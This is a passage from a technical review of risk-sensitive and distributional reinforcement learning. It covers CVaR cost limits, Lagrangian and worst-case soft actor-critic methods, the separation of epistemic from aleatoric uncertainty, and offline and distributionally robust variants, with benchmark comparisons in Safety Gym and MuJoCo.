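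Ma and colleagues trained their actors on the risk of the remaining return but tested them on the CVaR of whole episodes. This mismatch didn't prevent a useful improvement in Risky Mass Point, where the agents trained on CVaR scored best on their own measures. The experiments compare risk measures, not ways of applying a measure over time, so they don't show how much better an agent with a running total would have done.

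A user can sometimes correct for the mismatch by training at several levels and keeping the one with the best results over whole episodes. In the coin example, a state-by-state agent gambles if its level is above 0.83, so training it on CVaR(0.9) would produce the policy with the best static CVaR(0.5). With risk-conditioned DSAC, this search requires training only one agent, which covers every level. But a single level won't always be enough, since maximising the static objective can require different levels in different states.

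## How can a distribution be used to enforce a safety limit?

A policy trained on the distribution of returns can avoid only the harms that the reward penalises. Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route through a crowd, which always returns 100, or a longer, empty route, which always returns 90. On the short route the robot knocks someone over in one episode out of ten, but the reward depends only on delivery time and the accident doesn't delay the robot. Every quantile of the return is 10 higher on the short route, so a policy that maximises the mean, CVaR or any other distortion measure would choose it. Even a perfect critic would predict no spread in the short route's return, because that return never varies.

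The designer could subtract a penalty from the reward for each accident, but would have to guess its size. Kim, Lee and Oh (2023), in *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints*, point out that finding a reward that covers every safety guideline requires training the agent repeatedly. The alternative is to record harm as a separate cost, such as 1 for every time step in a hazardous area, and limit the total. This still depends on good measurement, since a robot can't count a collision it doesn't detect.

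### A price on harm

In the standard constrained problem, the agent maximises its expected return while its expected cost per episode, E[C], stays at or below a limit d. Most algorithms solve this with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which here is a price on harm and has nothing to do with the λ of entropic risk. The agent maximises

E[return] − λ ( E[C] − d )

With λ = 2, it gives up as much as 2 units of return to avoid 1 unit of cost. The algorithm adjusts the price as the agent learns:

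λ ← max( 0, λ + η (estimated cost − d) )

where η is a small step size. If d = 25, η = 0.01 and the estimated cost is 40, λ rises by 0.15 per update, and the actor puts more weight on avoiding harm. If the estimated cost drops to 20, λ falls by 0.05 per update. It settles where the estimated cost equals the limit, or at zero if the best policy stays below the limit anyway. When harm pays, an agent trained this way therefore tends to use up its whole allowance.

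SAC-Lagrangian, which Ha and colleagues developed in 2020, adds a cost critic Q_c to soft actor-critic (SAC). Its actor minimises

α log π(a|s) − Q(s,a) + λ Q_c(s,a)

The cost critic estimates an average, so two policies with the same average cost get the same penalty, however differently their costs vary.

### How a safe average can hide a dangerous tail

Suppose the cost per episode is Gaussian with a mean of 15 and a standard deviation σ of 10, and the limit is 25. The mean passes easily. To find the average cost of the worst share β of episodes, write the cost as 15 + 10X, where X is a standard normal variable with density φ and cumulative distribution Φ. The worst episodes are those with X above z = −Φ⁻¹(β), and the average of X among them is

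(1/β) ∫_z^∞ x φ(x) dx = φ(z)/β

because the derivative of φ(x) is −xφ(x). Since φ is symmetric, this gives

CVaR(β) = mean + σ · φ(Φ⁻¹(β))/β

For β = 0.1, σ is multiplied by 1.755, so the average cost over the worst tenth of episodes is 32.55. To bring that down to 25 with the same σ, the mean cost would have to fall to about 7.5.

Real costs can be much more lopsided. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives an example in which 90 of 100 episodes cost nothing and the other ten cost 100 each. The mean cost is 10, but the worst tenth of episodes average 100, four times the limit.

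### Worst-case soft actor-critic

*WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) introduced worst-case soft actor-critic, which puts the limit on the CVaR of the cost instead of its mean. It keeps SAC's two reward critics but makes the cost critic distributional, with one network for the mean of the remaining discounted cost and another for its variance. The algorithm uses the Gaussian formula to compute CVaR(β) from these two outputs. CVaR(β) then replaces Q_c in the actor's loss and the estimated cost in the update of λ. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) had already computed CVaR from a distributional critic in this way, but for returns.

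To train the two networks, the algorithm minimises the squared difference between the predicted and target means plus the squared difference between the predicted and target standard deviations. Unlike the Gaussian DSAC loss, this doesn't divide by the variance, so it needs no clipping of extreme targets. But it can underestimate the spread when each target comes from a single stored transition. Suppose the last step of an episode has a cost of 40 with probability 0.05 and zero otherwise, giving a mean of 2 and a true standard deviation of 8.7. The variance target, which is the squared cost minus the squared mean, is 1,596 after a bad outcome and negative, so in effect zero, after a good one. The network learns the average of the square roots of these targets, which is about 2.0. The Gaussian formula then gives an average cost of about 5.5 for the worst tenth of outcomes, when the true average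 is 20.

Yang and colleagues tested WCSAC in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks. A robot had to reach a goal near a hazardous area. Each time step in that area incurred a cost of 1, and the cost limit was 15. They trained three seeds per agent for 3 million steps, then ran 300 test episodes.

| Agent | Return | Mean cost | Mean of worst half | Mean of worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
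| SAC | 0.97 | 21.7 | 42.8 | 56.5 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.27 | 14.3 | 28.6 | 141.8 |
| WCSAC, β = 0.9 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 8.4 | 31.4 |
| WCSAC, β = 0.5 | 0.19 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 17.9 |
| WCSAC, β = 0.1 | −0.43 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 14.3 |

SAC-Lagrangian meets its cost limit on average, but the worst tenth of its episodes have an average cost more than nine times the limit and account for 99% of its total cost. WCSAC with β = 0.1 brings the average cost of the worst tenth just under the limit. Its return is the lowest in the table, though still far above the −20.1 from random actions.

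The improvement at β = 0.9, where the mean cost fell by 70% and the return doubled, probably has less to do with the tail, because that setting ignores only the best tenth of outcomes. The Gaussian formula may be part of the reason, since it is too strict at mild risk levels. If a tenth of episodes cost 143 and the rest cost nothing, the worst 90% average 15.9, but a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation gives 22.7. At β = 0.1 the same Gaussian is too lenient, giving about 90 instead of 143. With only three seeds, one poor SAC-Lagrangian run could also explain much of the gap.

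### Quantiles for cost

In *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022) replaced the Gaussian with an implicit quantile network and estimated CVaR(β) by averaging quantiles sampled from the top share β of costs. They first compared the two critics in a simple game in which a spy chooses how much risk to take on each mission, collecting information as reward and leaving traces as cost. Over 100 missions the total cost is nearly Gaussian, and both critics kept the worst tenth within the limit. In a second version, spies who had learned too little after five missions retired early, so the costs had two peaks. The Gaussian critic then met its limit only at mild risk levels, from β = 0.7 upwards. The quantile critic met it at every level tested, but at strict levels it stayed further below the limit than necessary.

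The experiments also included harder Safety Gym tasks, with ten seeds and 1,000 test episodes per agent. In PointGoal, a robot drives to a goal among several hazards. In CarButton, a car has to press the correct button while avoiding hazards and moving obstacles. The safety limit was 25 in both tasks.

| Agent | PointGoal: return | Mean cost | Worst half | CarButton: return | Mean cost | Worst half |
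|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 28.9 | 62.8 | 71.6 | 21.4 | 201.1 | 247.1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 17.8 | 24.5 | 30.1 | 0.5 | 26.2 | 35.1 |
| Gaussian, β = 1 | 23.1 | 40.4 | 61.2 | 11.5 | 65.0 | 80.9 |
| Gaussian, β = 0.5 | 19.5 | 37.2 | 38.3 | 7.1 | 58.5 | 63.0 |
| Quantile, β = 1 | 15.5 | 23.4 | 28.7 | 1.4 | 24.0 | 32.3 |
| Quantile, β = 0.5 | 9.2 | 20.8 | 22.6 | 0.6 | 16.0 | 20.1 |

Only the quantile version with β = 0.5 keeps the worst half of episodes within the limit. But its return on PointGoal is only a third of SAC's, and it hardly performs the task on CarButton. PPO-Lagrangian, which doesn't estimate a distribution, does about as well as the quantile version with β = 1.

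At β = 1 both critics constrain only the mean, so a better estimate of the tail can't explain why the average cost on PointGoal is 40.4 for the Gaussian version and 23.4 for the quantile version. Yang and colleagues found that the multiplier λ quickly settled at a small value in the Gaussian runs, although the policies were well over the limit. The critic underestimated the cost, so the algorithm lowered λ as if the policy were safe. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) also attributes unstable multipliers to inaccurate cost estimates.

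### Setting the price from real episodes

A direct remedy is to update λ from the costs the agent actually incurs. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, record the total costs of recent episodes and raise λ when the CVaR of those totals exceeds the limit. Their quantile cost critic still determines which actions the actor avoids, but λ no longer falls directly when the critic underestimates the cost.

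If the critic's quantiles have a root mean squared error of δ, its estimate of CVaR(β) is provably off by at most δ/√β. With δ = 5 and β = 0.1, that is 15.8, so a policy that the critic puts exactly at a limit of 25 could have a true tail cost as high as 40.8. A user can't check this bound in practice without knowing the true distribution. It also loosens as β shrinks, which is when an accurate estimate matters most.

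Keswani and colleagues report that their method had the lowest cost in seven of ten tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. On Ant with a speed limit, its mean cost was 3.6 and its return 3,104, compared with 10.6 and 2,846 for WCSAC. Both costs were far below the cost limit of 25, and comparing mean costs gives little information about the worst episodes.

### From single states to whole episodes

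Like RDSAC, WCSAC applies its risk measure to the rest of the episode from each stored state, not to the whole episode. Yang and colleagues convert a cost limit of 25 over 1,000 steps into a discounted limit of 2.5, assuming that costs arrive evenly. If a robot spends 25 consecutive steps in a hazard, the discounted cost from the moment it enters is about 22, about nine times the converted limit.

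The update of λ then averages the CVaRs of many states, and Kim and colleagues object that this average is not the CVaR over all episodes. If half of all starting positions always lead to a cost of 0 and the other half always lead to a cost of 40, the average CVaR is 20, which is below a limit of 25, but the worst tenth of episodes each have a cost of 40. In their tests, WCSAC's costs hardly changed between β = 1 and β = 0.25.

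Their own algorithm, safe distributional actor-critic (SDAC), estimates the mean and standard deviation of cost across all starting positions and limits

mean + σ · φ(Φ⁻¹(β))/β

In the example, the mean and standard deviation are both 20, so the score at β = 0.25 is about 45 and the policy fails. SDAC uses this score whatever the shape of the distribution, which can give a safer policy a worse score. A policy with a cost of 20 in every episode has a score of 20. If a tenth of its episodes had no cost instead, the mean would fall to 18, but the standard deviation would rise to 6 and the score at β = 0.1 would rise to 28.5. The safer policy would therefore fail a limit of 25 that the original policy meets. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is not coherent, and say that it may reduce uncertainty rather than risk.

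SDAC also doesn't use a multiplier. It searches within a trust region, which keeps each new policy close to the previous one, for the policy with the highest estimated return that meets every constraint. If no policy there meets them all, it takes a step that reduces all the costs that exceed their limits at once, while keeping the other costs within theirs. Its quantile critics learn from targets that span several steps, which are less biased than one-step targets.

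Kim and colleagues tested SDAC on four Safety Gym tasks with five seeds. At β = 0.25 it met the limit on all four, and its returns ranked in the middle or higher among the methods compared. The next best method had 1.78 times as many violations during training. They also tested SDAC on three simulated legged robots, which had to keep their balance, body height and stepping rhythm within limits. SDAC satisfied all three constraints in about half as many steps as the runner-up, while WCSAC did not satisfy them. The robot tests used β = 1, so they support SDAC's method of handling several constraints but do not test its limit on the tail.

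Other designs vary what the limit covers. *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang and Weng, 2021) allows several definitions of safety within one distributional framework. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version of WCSAC for teams of agents, each with its own CVaR limit and multiplier.

### A test of the worst tenth

Tetteh and Fleming measured whether constrained agents keep their worst tenth of episodes within the cost limit, using the undiscounted costs of 100 complete episodes per trained policy. They first tested five standard algorithms that limit only expected cost. On three navigation tasks, the worst tenth of episodes had costs between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit of 25.

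They then tried four stronger types of constraint on PointGoal1 and PointButton1, in 38 training runs with one seed each. One type used a quantile critic for each state and action, and another added the remaining cost budget to the state. As the penalties grew, return on PointGoal1 approached zero, but the worst tenth still had a cost above about 130. An agent with no return can still have a high cost, because a robot that gets stuck in a hazard incurs more cost at every remaining step. Yang and colleagues observed this early in training.

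These results are hard to reconcile with those of Yang and colleagues, whose quantile version had an average cost of 20.8 on PointGoal and 22.6 in the worst half. The milder half must then have averaged 19, so the worst tenth can't have averaged more than 37. Tetteh and Fleming used a newer version of the benchmark and different implementations, and one of these differences may explain the conflict. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) also reports good results for an agent with a constraint-aware state, which had costs similar to WCSAC's and higher returns in most environments. However, it ran WCSAC at β = 0.9, which is almost risk-neutral.

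Tetteh and Fleming's last algorithm, OQ-SAC, penalises the worst quarter of predicted costs and explores optimistically. The table compares its results with those of SAC-Lagrangian, averaged over three seeds.

| Task | OQ-SAC: return | Mean cost | Worst tenth | SAC-Lagrangian: return | Mean cost | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 | 0 | 0 | 3,255 | 308 | 597 |
| Hopper | 2,877 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1,164 | 70 | 97 |
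| Ant | 2,656 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2,909 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| PointGoal2 | 4.6 | 58 | 358 | −0.2 | 55 | 475 |
| PointPush1 | −0.1 | 20 | 204 | 0.0 | 8 | 76 |

In the first three tasks, which penalise a robot for moving too fast, OQ-SAC kept the worst tenth within the limit on every seed. A version that penalised only the mean cost also met this standard on HalfCheetah and Hopper, so the tail estimate was not necessary there. WCSAC met it on HalfCheetah and Ant but not on Hopper or Walker2d. No method met it on any of the four navigation tasks.

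Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail is controllable when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. A running robot can slow down and still earn most of its reward, but a robot that has to cross a crowded area may have no such option. On PointButton1, only 7% of OQ-SAC's test episodes stayed within the limit. In a single-seed test on PointGoal1, increasing the number of hazards from one to eight raised the worst tenth from 41 to 177, while return stayed near 27. A distributional critic can help the actor identify the safer of its available actions, but it can't create a safe way to do the task if none exists.

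### Harm during training and within the limit

A policy can meet a CVaR limit and still have disastrous episodes. If the limit is an average of 25 unsafe steps over the worst tenth of episodes, one episode in 400 could have 1,000 unsafe steps if all the others had none. A stricter β makes such episodes rarer, but estimating a smaller tail takes more data.

The agent also does harm before it meets the limit. At the start, the cost critic has no data on hazards, and λ rises only after the estimated cost exceeds the limit. Yang and colleagues usually give λ a higher learning rate than the networks so it reacts sooner, but they acknowledge that they can't ensure safe training and have no proof of convergence. *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* makes the same criticism of most constrained methods, and says the exceptions it lists handle only simple limits on expected cost. Even an agent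 that met such a limit throughout training could do a lot of harm. PointGoal training lasted 4.5 million steps, so an agent that averaged exactly 25 unsafe steps per 1,000 from the beginning would still take 112,500 unsafe steps.

A final policy's test score doesn't include safety violations during training, so *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) counts those separately from the violation rate in testing. The distinction matters little if training happens in an accurate simulator, but a robot that learns in the real world can injure someone in either phase.

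### Checking each action before it happens

A hard filter checks each action the policy proposes, rather than an average over episodes, and replaces any action that could lead to an unsafe state. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop, so the filter brakes before the gap to an obstacle falls below 10 metres. Such a filter can protect an untrained agent as well as a trained one.

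The filter depends on an accurate model of the system. If a wet road halves the braking force, the car needs 20 metres to stop, and the filter acts too late. A learned critic can replace the model, and Kim and colleagues cite methods that execute only the actions such a critic classifies as safe. Yang and colleagues say that one of these methods, which deliberately overestimates costs, leads to fewer catastrophic failures during training. But such a filter is only as reliable as the critic's estimates, which are least accurate for states the agent has rarely visited.

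## Does a wide return distribution mean that the agent is uncertain?

The return distribution that a distributional critic learns describes aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness in the environment and the policy that remains however much data the agent collects. It does not measure epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance that more data can reduce, so a wide range of predicted returns does not show that a state is unfamiliar.

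Suppose a robot can press one of two buttons. It has pressed the first 10,000 times and received 0 or 10 equally often. It has never pressed the second, which always gives the same reward, either 0 or 10. A perfect critic would show a wide return distribution for the first button, although the robot has nothing left to learn about it, and a single point for the second, which the robot knows almost nothing about. In a deterministic task with a deterministic policy, a perfect critic would show no spread anywhere.

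### What a critic outputs where it has no data

Training corrects the critic's quantiles only at recorded states and actions. Elsewhere, they depend on how the network extrapolates. Most critics use ReLU units, which make the network piecewise linear, so each quantile eventually follows a straight line as an input moves away from the data. For example, if a sensor reading is x units above its training range, the lower quantile might be 40 + 3x and the upper quantile 50 + 2x. The gap between them is 10 at the edge of the data and zero at x = 10, where the critic predicts a return of 70 with no spread, in a state it has never seen. With other slopes, the gap would widen. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that ReLU networks can give arbitrary uncertainty estimates for extreme inputs.

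A risk measure can't correct this, because the worst tenth of a distribution concentrated at 70 also averages 70. An agent trained on CVaR could therefore enter an unfamiliar state without added caution.

In states that the agent does visit, the Gaussian critic's σ mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. In the derivation by Duan and colleagues described earlier, σ tends to grow as long as

σ² < variance of the targets + (bias of the target)² + variance of the errors in Q

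If the target is unbiased and the standard deviation is 3 for the targets and 4 for the errors in Q, σ grows to about 5. It would also reach 5 if Q were exact and the targets had a standard deviation of 5. In the first case σ is inflated, and the random draws in the targets carry that inflation back to earlier states.

This growth in σ may help against overestimation, but it makes controlling risk harder, because an agent that penalised σ would avoid safe actions whose values the critic estimates badly. It also does not make σ a reliable way to detect unfamiliar states, because σ can grow this way only where the critic has data to train on.

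### Comparing critics to find ignorance

Two critics trained separately should agree where they have plenty of data and may differ where they have little. Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used this to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. If critic A outputs quantiles Aᵢ and critic B outputs quantiles Bᵢ, their estimates are

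epistemic variance = ½ × average of (Aᵢ − Bᵢ)²

aleatoric variance = covariance of Aᵢ and Bᵢ across the quantiles

The factor of ½ is there because the difference between two independent estimates has twice the variance of either one.

| Situation | Critic A | Critic B | Epistemic variance | Aleatoric variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar gamble | 0, 10 | 0, 10 | 0 | 25 |
| Unfamiliar action | 2, 2 | 8, 8 | 18 | 0 |
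| Partly familiar gamble | 0, 6 | 4, 14 | 20 | 15 |

In the second row, each critic predicts a certain return, and only the comparison reveals that neither knows it.

Clements and colleagues prove that both estimates are right on average if the two networks are independent samples from the range of networks that fit the data. They also prove that the spread of a single critic's quantiles overestimates aleatoric variance on average, because errors that differ from one quantile to the next push the quantiles apart. Errors that shift every quantile equally don't change the spread, as in the second row, so a single critic's spread can't reveal them.

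They tested the method on a small grid with a cliff. The short route along the ledge returns 4.8 on average, but wind knocks the agent off with a probability of 5%. The safe route always returns 4. Their agent, based on the quantile algorithm QR-DQN, lowers an action's value in proportion to its aleatoric uncertainty and adds random noise in proportion to its epistemic uncertainty, so it tries unfamiliar actions more often. Across 30 seeds, it fell less often during training than QR-DQN or a risk-neutral version of itself. A version that measured aleatoric uncertainty from the spread of one critic's return distribution also learned the safe route, but took longer and fell more often, because early in training it counted epistemic uncertainty as aleatoric.

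The uncertainty estimates work only if the critics' errors are independent. Clements and colleagues encourage this by pulling each network's weights towards different random values. In a test with ten neurons per layer, the errors of different outputs were still strongly correlated, which made the estimates poor. With 100 neurons per layer, the estimates came close to those from an ensemble of 20 networks.

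A harder problem is that both critics learn from the same targets. Suppose an agent has often walked through a door but knows little about the room behind it. If the current estimate of the room's value is wrong, both critics learn the same wrong value for walking through the door, so they agree. Clements and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate measures uncertainty about the one-step target, not the whole return. It can still identify rarely tried actions, which is enough to guide exploration, but it can miss how little the agent knows about what happens later.

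*Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) applies the same decomposition to ensembles of distributional agents. Adding critics makes the estimate less noisy, but the critics aren't guaranteed to disagree far from the training data. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* also examines posterior networks, which output a distribution over possible return distributions. Their epistemic uncertainty provably increases far from the training data. Deep kernel learning, another method in the paper, also has this property but can't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

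### Exploring the unfamiliar but not the noisy

Telling ignorance from chance matters for exploration because only ignorance is worth investigating. An agent that seeks out uncertainty of every kind can keep returning to a noisy area from which it has nothing more to learn, while one that avoids uncertainty of every kind may never find a better route. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OVD-Explorer*, address this for continuous control with a method built on quantile DSAC. (They are a different team from the one behind DSAC-D.)

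OVD-Explorer uses the two critics to estimate epistemic and aleatoric standard deviations, σₑ and σₐ. It adds a multiple k of σₑ to the mean return to get an optimistic value, and subtracts the same amount to get a pessimistic one. An action's score is the share of a return distribution, centred on the pessimistic value, that lies below the optimistic one. If that distribution is Gaussian, the score is

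Φ(2k σₑ / σₐ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With k = 1 and σₐ = 4, raising σₑ from 2 to 4 raises the score from 0.84 to 0.98. With σₑ = 2, doubling σₐ to 8 lowers it to 0.69. The method therefore favours actions whose returns are uncertain mainly because the agent hasn't tried them.

When the agent collects data, it shifts the actor's mean action slightly to raise this score. In the published formula, the slope of the optimistic return sets the direction of the shift, and the score only scales its size. Noise therefore affects how far the agent departs from its policy more than which direction it takes.

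In GridChaos, the first test, an agent has to cross a square with a different amount of noise in each quarter and earns 100 only if it reaches the goal. Over five runs on the standard map, OVD-Explorer averaged 59, or about three successful runs. Quantile DSAC averaged 0, and DOAC, which is optimistic but ignores noise, averaged 3. OVD-Explorer's advantage was smaller when the area around the goal was noisier than the rest. In one such setting, it and DOAC both averaged 40, and OVD-Explorer averaged 60 without its pessimistic adjustment, although a difference of 20 is only one success in five runs.

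Liu and colleagues also ran ten seeds on each of five standard MuJoCo tasks and five with random disturbances. The better version of OVD-Explorer averaged 7,154 on the standard tasks, against 6,229 for DSAC, a gain of 15%. On the noisy tasks it averaged 423, against 408 for DSAC, a gain of less than 4%. If avoiding noise were the main benefit, the gain should have been larger on the noisy tasks. Optimism alone doesn't explain the results either, since DOAC averaged less than DSAC on both sets.

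### Learning from fixed data

An agent that explores can correct an overestimated action by trying it. An offline agent has only a fixed dataset, so it can't. When the data contain few or no examples of an action, the critic may overestimate it, and the actor then favours it. Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani (2021), in *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a distributional critic has the same problem, because the distribution it learns doesn't include the uncertainty that comes from limited data. Their algorithm, CODAC, adds a penalty to the critic of quantile DSAC, which a different Ma and colleagues developed.

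The critic minimises

w × (average quantile at actions the actor favours − average quantile at recorded actions) + the usual quantile loss

where w sets the strength of the penalty. The first part pushes down the returns of actions that look attractive and pushes up those of actions in the data. Where the actor favours recorded actions, the two pushes largely cancel.

In the simplest exact version, each update lowers every quantile of an action by

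(w/2) × (p_actor − p_data) / p_data

Here p_data is how often the data contain the action in that state, and p_actor is how often the actor would choose it. With w = 1, if an action appears 10% of the time in the data and the actor would choose it 50% of the time, its estimated return drops by 2. If the only other action appears 90% of the time and the actor would choose it 50% of the time, its estimated return rises by 0.22. All quantiles of an action's return shift by the same amount, so CODAC represents a lack of data as a lower return instead of a wider distribution. An unfamiliar action's mean and CVaR both fall, which discourages even a risk-neutral agent from choosing it.

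For a finite problem, Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani prove that if every action's penalty is positive and large enough, then with high probability no estimated quantile is higher than the true one. With 100 states, four actions, 1,000 samples of each action in each state, 95% confidence and returns between 0 and 100, their formula requires a reduction of at least 228 per update, more than twice the range of returns. The proof also assumes that returns are spread over the whole range without gaps, which excludes tasks where a crash is far worse than any ordinary outcome. The theorem shows why the penalty pushes estimates in the right direction, but its guarantee doesn't extend to practical agents.

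For their main test, they used all the data that a risk-neutral DSAC agent had collected while learning two navigation tasks with a danger zone, similar to those used to test RDSAC. They trained one version of CODAC to optimise the mean return and another to optimise CVaR(0.1). ORAAC, an earlier distributional method, also optimises CVaR but stays close to the actions in the data. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) applies a similar penalty to an ordinary critic. The table gives results from 100 test episodes, averaged over five seeds, including the total number of steps inside the danger zone.

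| Agent | PointMass: average | Worst tenth | Steps in zone | Ant: average | Worst tenth | Steps in zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSAC, which collected the data | −7.7 | −49.9 | 94 | −866 | −1,423 | 2,247 |
| CODAC, trained on CVaR(0.1) | −6.1 | −14.7 | 0 | −456 | −687 | 348 |
| CODAC, trained on the mean | −8.6 | −52.0 | 108 | −433 | −847 | 936 |
| ORAAC | −10.7 | −64.1 | 139 | −788 | −1,247 | 1,196 |
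| CQL | −7.5 | −43.4 | 93 | −968 | −1,887 | 1,854 |

Both versions of CODAC penalise unfamiliar actions, but on PointMass only the one trained on CVaR stays out of the zone. The risk measure must be the reason, because the data contain plenty of experience of the zone and the penalty on unfamiliar actions therefore doesn't discourage entering it.

The penalty on actions the data doesn't support is still essential. On three standard datasets, CODAC scored between 94 and 112 with the penalty and between 6 and 26 without it, on a scale where an expert scores about 100. On another dataset, for the two-legged Walker2d, ORAAC's critic predicted an average return of 770,000 when the policy earned 118, while CODAC predicted 98 and earned 127. CODAC's estimates can also be far too low. On a different dataset, it predicted 40 and earned 370. Such a critic can steer an agent away from unsupported actions,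 but a user can't read the true risk from its estimates.

On locomotion tasks with random damage to the robot, training on CVaR gave a better CVaR than training on the mean in only about half of the datasets. Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani suggest that noisier CVaR estimates make training unstable. They also chose the penalty's strength by testing policies in the environment, which someone who must learn offline for safety reasons may be unable to do.

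Penalising the whole distribution seems unnecessary if only the average matters. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) added a CODAC-style penalty to an offline scheduling algorithm that already penalised mean values. Even the best penalty strength tested made the average gap in schedule length 1.59% larger, and the strongest badly destabilised training. The paper leaves open whether the penalty would help with a risk-sensitive goal.

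### What CVaR guarantees when the environment changes

Even an agent with unlimited data from a simulator may lack information about the environment where it will be used. CVaR gives some protection against this because, as mentioned earlier, multiplying the probabilities of outcomes by at most 1/β can't push the average return below CVaR(β).

To see why, let p be the original probabilities of the returns z, and let q be new ones with q ≤ p/β. For any threshold b,

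Σ q z ≥ b − Σ q (b − z)₊ ≥ b − (1/β) Σ p (b − z)₊

The first step holds because z is never below b − (b − z)₊, and the second because q is at most p/β. If b is the β-quantile of the original returns, the last expression is CVaR(β). The new average therefore can't be lower than CVaR(β), and it equals CVaR(β) when q puts all the probability on the worst fraction β of outcomes.

Suppose a simulated robot gets a return of 100 in 90% of episodes, 60 in the 8% where it slips, and 0 in the 2% where it falls. Its average return is 94.8 and its CVaR(0.1) is 48. If a wet floor made slips and falls five times as common, the average would drop to 74. The average stays at or above 48 as long as no outcome becomes more than ten times as likely.

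The guarantee fails if the real building has a staircase that the simulator lacks. Suppose the robot falls down it in 30% of episodes, each fall gives a return of −200, and the other outcomes keep their proportions. The average return is then about 6. The simulator never produced a return of −200, so reweighting its outcomes cannot include one, even with a smaller β. In practice, the critic must also accurately estimate the outcomes that the simulator does produce.

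Small changes in probability at each step can also compound to exceed the limit over an episode. Suppose the chance of a gust of wind doubles from 1% to 2% at each of 100 steps, and each gust lowers the return by the same amount. An episode with exactly five gusts becomes about twelve times as likely, which exceeds the tenfold increase that CVaR(0.1) allows.

### A test of risk aversion under shift

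Enders and colleagues tested whether risk aversion helps in practice, using their version of SAC with entropic risk and discrete actions. On a 5×5 grid, an agent collects items that appear at random and delivers them to a fixed cell. It receives a reward of 15 per delivery and −1 per move. They trained it with items appearing mostly in certain cells, then tested it with eleven other patterns. As a benchmark, they measured how much an agent trained on each new pattern outperformed a simple greedy rule.

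Ordinary SAC achieved 20% of that improvement on the new patterns, while the risk-averse version achieved up to 53%. Two simpler methods did better: keeping a larger entropy bonus throughout training reached 60%, and replacing at least 40% of item locations in the training data with random ones reached about 60–80%. The random locations exposed the agent to situations that were rare in the original pattern, which a risk measure can't do.

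On the original pattern, risk aversion performed better than ordinary SAC, while the larger entropy bonus made performance worse. Enders and colleagues suggest that penalising variance may have helped the agent learn. But strong risk aversion made training unstable and eventually caused it to fail. Their critic doesn't learn a return distribution, so the results concern risk aversion in general, not distributional critics.

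### Distributionally robust is not distributional

Distributionally robust soft actor-critic (DR-SAC) is easy to confuse with DSAC, but the "distribution" in its name is that of next states, which may change between training and use. In *DR-SAC*, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2025) train it on a fixed dataset, using ordinary critics that estimate a single Q-value.

At each state and action, DR-SAC assumes that the true next-state probabilities lie within a KL divergence δ of those in the data, and it plans for the worst of them. Searching over all such distributions directly would be impossible, but an equivalent formula needs a search over only one positive number, x:

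target = r + γ max over x of { −x log E[ exp(−V(s′)/x) ] − xδ }

V(s′) is the soft value of the next state. The first term in the braces is the entropic risk of that value, with a risk aversion of 1/x. DR-SAC therefore in effect applies entropic risk at every step and adjusts its caution to the assumed error.

For example, suppose the next state is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. With δ = 0.044, the probability of the bad state can double to 0.2, which lowers the value the agent plans for from 9 to 8. But if the bad state has zero probability in the data, giving it any positive probability makes the KL divergence infinite, so DR-SAC, like CVaR, can't account for it. DR-SAC does allow for a change at every step, so it covers small changes that build up over an episode, but it may be too pessimistic.

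The expectation inside the logarithm requires several possible next states for each action, but the dataset usually contains only one. Cui and colleagues train a generative model to produce more. They also train a network to predict the best x, which takes less than 2% of the time needed to search for it at every state and action. The generative model is trained on limited data, so it may be least accurate where the agent most needs protection.

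DR-SAC was compared with SAC and other offline methods on five simulated tasks, with the physics changed or noise added after training. The most striking result, an average reward 9.8 times that of SAC, comes from one setting in LunarLander, with engine power reduced by 30%. The ratio depends as much on SAC's poor score as on DR-SAC's good one. DR-SAC scored 240 with power reduced by 20%, so unless it did better with even less power, SAC must have scored below 25 in the 30% test.

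At a 20% power reduction, every other method scored below 180. The other gains were smaller. On Pendulum, DR-SAC scored 35% higher than SAC when the pendulum's length changed by 20%. On HalfCheetah, it stayed above 6,300 when the damping of the robot's back joints changed by up to 50%, while SAC's score fell below 5,950, a difference of about 6%. DR-SAC took up to 2.6 times as long to train as SAC. RFQI, an earlier robust method, was similarly robust on some tasks but took up to 23 times as long to train as DR-SAC.

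Cui and colleagues didn't test DSAC or any agent trained on CVaR, so their results don't show whether planning for different physics works better than avoiding the worst returns in the original environment.

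## What has been shown in driving, flight, robots and power systems?

An applied study needs two comparisons to show that risk aversion makes a controller safer. The first compares soft actor-critic (SAC) with a DSAC agent that maximises the average return, to measure the effect of the distributional critic. The second compares that DSAC agent with one that has the same critic but maximises a risk measure, to measure the effect of risk aversion. Among the studies in this section, only those on flight control and wind power make both. The driving and drone studies don't train a risk-averse agent, and the risk-averse walking robots use algorithms other than DSAC.

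### Driving and racing

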